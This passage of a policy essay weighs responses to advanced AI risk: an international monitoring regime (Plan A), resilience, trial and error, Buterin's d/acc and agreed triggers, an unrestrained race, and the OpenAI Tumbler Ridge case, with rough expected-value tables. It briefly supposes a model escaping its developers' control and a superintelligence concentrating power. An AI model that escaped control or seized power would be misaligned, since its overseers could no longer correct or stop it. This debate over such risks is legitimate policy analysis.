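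A monitoring regime clearly responds to predicted harm. Whether it restricts the wrong people depends on which danger it is meant to prevent. A limit on training burdens a company that has done nothing wrong if the fear is that terrorists will misuse its model, but the company would be directly responsible if the model escaped its control. A treaty that the Senate ratified and Congress wrote into law would not bypass normal government, unlike the unpublished letter that shut down Anthropic's models in June 2026.

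Kapoor and Narayanan also ask supporters of extraordinary measures where they would stop, such as whether they would require approval for every new model or restrict researchers' travel. MIRI would stop short of monitoring home computers, though better algorithms would make that limit harder to maintain.

Building resilience restricts liberty much less than monitoring does. Governments would pay for AI-assisted security testing of hospitals, schools and power grids, and reward people who report software flaws. They would also screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials. This involves some surveillance, but mainly of laboratories and their suppliers.

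Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs action from far more people and agencies than nonproliferation does, and that decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures have made it hard for the American government to act. They suspect this is why unilateral orders are so tempting. The state-capacity objection therefore applies to their plan too, but partial success would be worth more than it would under monitoring. Securing even half of a country's hospitals makes it safer, whereas a monitoring regime that found half the world's chips would leave plenty for a covert project.

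Resilience might not be enough against a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures they think would help in any future, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They also favour releasing open models and having several regulators compete, but admit that both could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would take these steps cautiously and be ready to change course.

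Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They doubt that it has automated open-ended research yet, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in their first tests. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, but on well-specified tasks, where Kapoor et al. already accept that progress is rapid. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want serious reform of existing institutions. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper by Jackson (2026), also argues for making resilience a core part of national AI strategy.

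### Trial and error

Séb Krier would rely on the trial and error by which societies have usually adapted to new technology. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes him making an exception for a narrow set of risks, such as biosecurity, where he thinks precaution is justified. For other risks, he would prefer competing or distributed institutions, which might reduce the need for one global regime. He also thinks people have to develop a technology to understand it, and that the world would be far worse off if companies had paused at GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

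Plan A agrees about GPT-2, which is why it would let AI advance a long way before the pause. It says this would allow ten years of trial and error, while a race would allow a few months at most. Krier's argument about learning is therefore a bigger problem for the MIRI agreement, which would stop companies from building the more capable models that researchers might need to study.

Competing regulators would threaten liberty less than a single regime, since none of them could shut down AI everywhere. But each would need its own experts, who are already scarce, and companies could move to whichever country had the weakest rules. Trial and error also works only if society survives its errors. It would presumably survive bad legal advice from a chatbot, but the planners fear that people would have no chance to correct a mistake with a superintelligence.

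### Defensive technology and agreed triggers

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, supports what he calls d/acc, the rapid development of technologies that protect people without concentrating power. In a statement quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, he lists cryptography, secure and open hardware, pandemic protection, secure food supplies and better ways for the public to establish what is true. He thinks these are worth having whether or not superintelligence is near.

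Most of these defences would restrict liberty very little, and cryptography would protect it. Private groups could do much of the software work, although governments would have to help prepare for pandemics. The same research could make a monitoring regime less intrusive, because inspectors need secure hardware and cryptographic proofs to check a data centre without reading its data. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the defences are good but says they would not be enough against a superintelligence, and he thinks Buterin realises this.

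Buterin proposes agreeing in advance on events that would justify stronger measures. His examples are super-pandemics, unemployment above 25%, and an event involving "slaughterbots" (small autonomous weapons). If enough of these happened within a set period, both sides would become much more open to slowing or pausing AI.

The bargain could appeal to both sides because they disagree about how likely the triggers are to be reached. If sceptics put the chance at 5% and regard a pause as a loss of 100 units, their expected loss would be only five units. People who want a pause and put the chance at 60% would think they were more likely than not to get one.

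Mowshowitz would welcome such a deal if it were credible, but he asks who would make it and why anyone would expect the parties to honour it. He says developers have rushed past many things people used to consider obvious red lines. A law that took effect automatically would be harder to ignore than a promise, but a legislature could repeal it. UN sanctions returned automatically under the Iran deal, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

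The triggers might also come too late. A superintelligence could arrive before unemployment reached 25%, and governments could not build an inspectorate within a few weeks of a trigger. They would need to have already located the chips and tested the inspection equipment, so some of the monitoring would have to start before the evidence meant to justify it appeared.

Scott Alexander takes a view of timing similar to Buterin's in Astral Codex Ten, although he is more confident about what the evidence will show. He does not expect governments to consider Plan A until 2028 or 2029, when he thinks the danger will be much clearer, and wants them to take low-risk, reversible steps until then.

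### An unrestrained race

Some people want to develop AI faster because they think it is extraordinarily powerful. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the West must not slow the development of its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up work on offensive ones, and that it must keep control of the technology's direction.

Regulators would have little to do in a race, which appeals to anyone who doubts their competence. But security agencies would have the difficult job of stopping rivals from stealing models, and any government that hoped to control the winner would also need to be highly capable.

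An AI race could greatly reduce liberty. Alexander thinks that if people keep control of AI, one company will probably win the race. That company might use a superintelligence to take power, or it might dominate the economy as Google dominates search and collect the income that now goes to workers. Its government might then share in the gains or seize the company. He says critics who reject Plan A owe people an explanation of how they would prevent this without sacrificing anything.

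Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that no company has a large enough lead, because open-weight models are only months behind. That is good evidence about the present, but a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI began to improve itself very quickly. A race also would not necessarily keep the government out of AI. The Trump administration opposes global controls and wants the United States to win, yet it cut off Anthropic's newest models within hours.

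### Surveillance that already exists

Alexander thinks critics of Plan A overlook how much surveillance they already accept. His bank knows where he bought a $9.99 sandwich and might alert the government if the seller were Iranian. He says everyone laughed at the cryptocurrency movement when it tried to escape this system. His worst example from AI is OpenAI's monitoring of the user who later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

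News reports largely support his account. In June 2025 an automated system flagged conversations in which Jesse Van Rootselaar had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. The employees who reviewed them disagreed. Some saw a possible real threat and wanted to tell the police, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI banned the account without contacting the police. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company said that the posts did not show "an imminent and credible risk" and that reporting too readily raises privacy concerns and can send police to people's homes unannounced.

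On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed two people at home and six at a school. Police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns (Castanet, *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*), and firearms had once been temporarily removed (Financial Express). OpenAI later apologised for not alerting the authorities. Lawsuits allege that its global affairs team overruled recommendations to call the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

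Alexander uses the case to suggest that companies already report people to the government for saying the wrong thing to a chatbot. The company did read the conversations but decided not to report them.

Existing surveillance weakens the civil liberties objection to some parts of a monitoring regime. Someone who accepts that a bank records every purchase has little reason to call a register of data-centre chips totalitarian. The added loss of privacy is small and falls mostly on companies.

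The shooting strengthens the objection to reading people's conversations, because it led to demands for more monitoring. Canada's AI minister was reportedly considering pressing companies to report more chats to the police. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist objected to using the country's proposed Online Harms Act for this. He explains that the bill had exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for harmful content, with a narrow exception for child sexual abuse. The government had added such protections after an earlier plan was criticized for encouraging surveillance. Similar pressure after another attack could make it hard to keep Plan A's promise not to store conversations.

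In June the Canadian government introduced a different bill, which would create a regulator and require chatbots to reduce the risk of users seeking harmful content. According to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots, spurred by school shooting*, officials said the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, so it might not be working until the end of 2028. In *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, Osler expects the bill's broad definition to cover general assistants as well as AI companions. The case gives some support to both objections. Monitoring produced a warning, but OpenAI only banned the account, and its failure to tell the police became an argument for more monitoring.

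### Putting numbers on the comparison

The benefit of a monitoring regime depends heavily on the size of the danger. A regime that removed 30% of the risk of an AI catastrophe would lower a 10% risk by three percentage points, but a 0.1% risk by only 0.03 points.

Now suppose the regime raises the chance of a lasting tyranny by half a percentage point. On Bryan Caplan's guesses, making a single world government two percentage points more likely would have that effect. If tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad, the regime is worth having when the risk of catastrophe is 10% but not when it is 0.1%. The break-even risk is about 1.7%.

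The regime may also remove much less than 30% of the risk. Suppose inspectors would detect 80% of dangerous projects and governments would stop one in ten of those. The planners estimate a 52% chance that their agreement lasts ten years without collapse or serious impairment. If a failed agreement removes no risk, the regime removes 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.52, or about 4%. Low figures deserve to be taken seriously because, as Friedman argues, monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot make governments keep wanting the agreement.

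| Risk of catastrophe without the regime | Points saved if it removes 30% | Net result after 0.5 points of added tyranny | Points saved if it removes 4% | Net result after 0.5 points of added tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | +2.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 1% | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.04 | −0.46 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | −0.47 | 0.004 | −0.5 |

At 4%, the regime does more harm than good even when the risk of catastrophe is 10%. The benefit shrinks because governments fail to act, but a later government could still misuse the customer records, inspectors and network taps. A very weak regime might also be less useful to a tyrant, though a government that is bad at finding hidden chips can still be good at watching the companies that registered.

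The comparison also depends on the alternative. If resilience would remove a fifth of the 10% risk, and a government could fund only one of the two policies, the regime's advantage before counting the risk of tyranny would fall from three points to one. But the regime might reduce the risk of tyranny compared with a race. If it prevented one point of that risk by stopping a single company from winning, and added half a point through its own powers, it would be worth having even if AI posed no other danger.

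All these inputs are guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe the way an insurer estimates that of a car accident, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model. Forecasters' figures often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation might make a catastrophe more likely, so even the direction of a policy's effect can be uncertain.

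They compare the risk of an AI takeover to that of the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had an estimated 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled whether it would. They think research could similarly show whether the danger from AI is real, which is a reason to gather evidence before restricting people. The analogy is less reassuring if the decisive evidence would come from building the dangerous system.

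Liberty is also hard to quantify. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they see no clear way to measure the harm of violating that principle. They prefer policies that people with different values can accept and that still help, or at least do no harm, if the main assumptions turn out to be wrong.

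That is a good reason to start with resilience, but judgement is still needed. A government that refuses to act on a disputed danger is also risking other people's lives on its view of the evidence. The sums are most useful for showing what someone has to believe to support the regime. A person who accepts the half-point estimate of the regime's harm and thinks it would remove 30% of the risk should support it only if they put that risk above 1.7%.

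### How capable AI will become

Buterin noticed that supporters and opponents of Plan A hold incompatible views of how fast AI will advance and how much it will matter. In every scenario the planners consider, superintelligence arrives by 2040 unless people make an enormous effort to stop it. Many opponents call the plan naive about governments and dangerous to freedom, but do not seem worried that a superintelligence would concentrate power or leave people with none. Buterin says these priorities make sense if AI is a normal technology, but not if superintelligence is possible by 2030.

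He does not know which view is right. He would oppose the plan if he were confident that AI was normal, but would be closer to supporting it if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive in 2030, because he thinks the other options would then be even more naive than the plan. Mowshowitz agrees that this is the main disagreement and accepts that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

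The division is not perfect. One of Mowshowitz's readers suggested that even people who doubt superintelligence might want a pause to prevent mass cyberattacks. Krier says that asking whether he believes in superintelligence misses the point, because he questions whether it must be a single entity with its own drives. One of the planners replied that Krier does not believe in superintelligence as the planners define it, since he expects people to keep their jobs after it arrives.

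Other critics accept most of the planners' premise. Tom Davidson, whose "dry tinder" objection Forethought published, worries about Plan A because he thinks AI could improve explosively if the deal collapsed. Nate Soares of MIRI expects people working with AI on alignment to reach wrong answers, and would prefer to shut down AI development. He still thinks trying Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to do that.

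*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also takes the prospect of very capable AI seriously. The privacy objection depends on that prospect, because the more people relied on AI, the more a government could read. Evidence that AI is advancing quickly would therefore strengthen the case for limiting it, but also the privacy objection to network taps.
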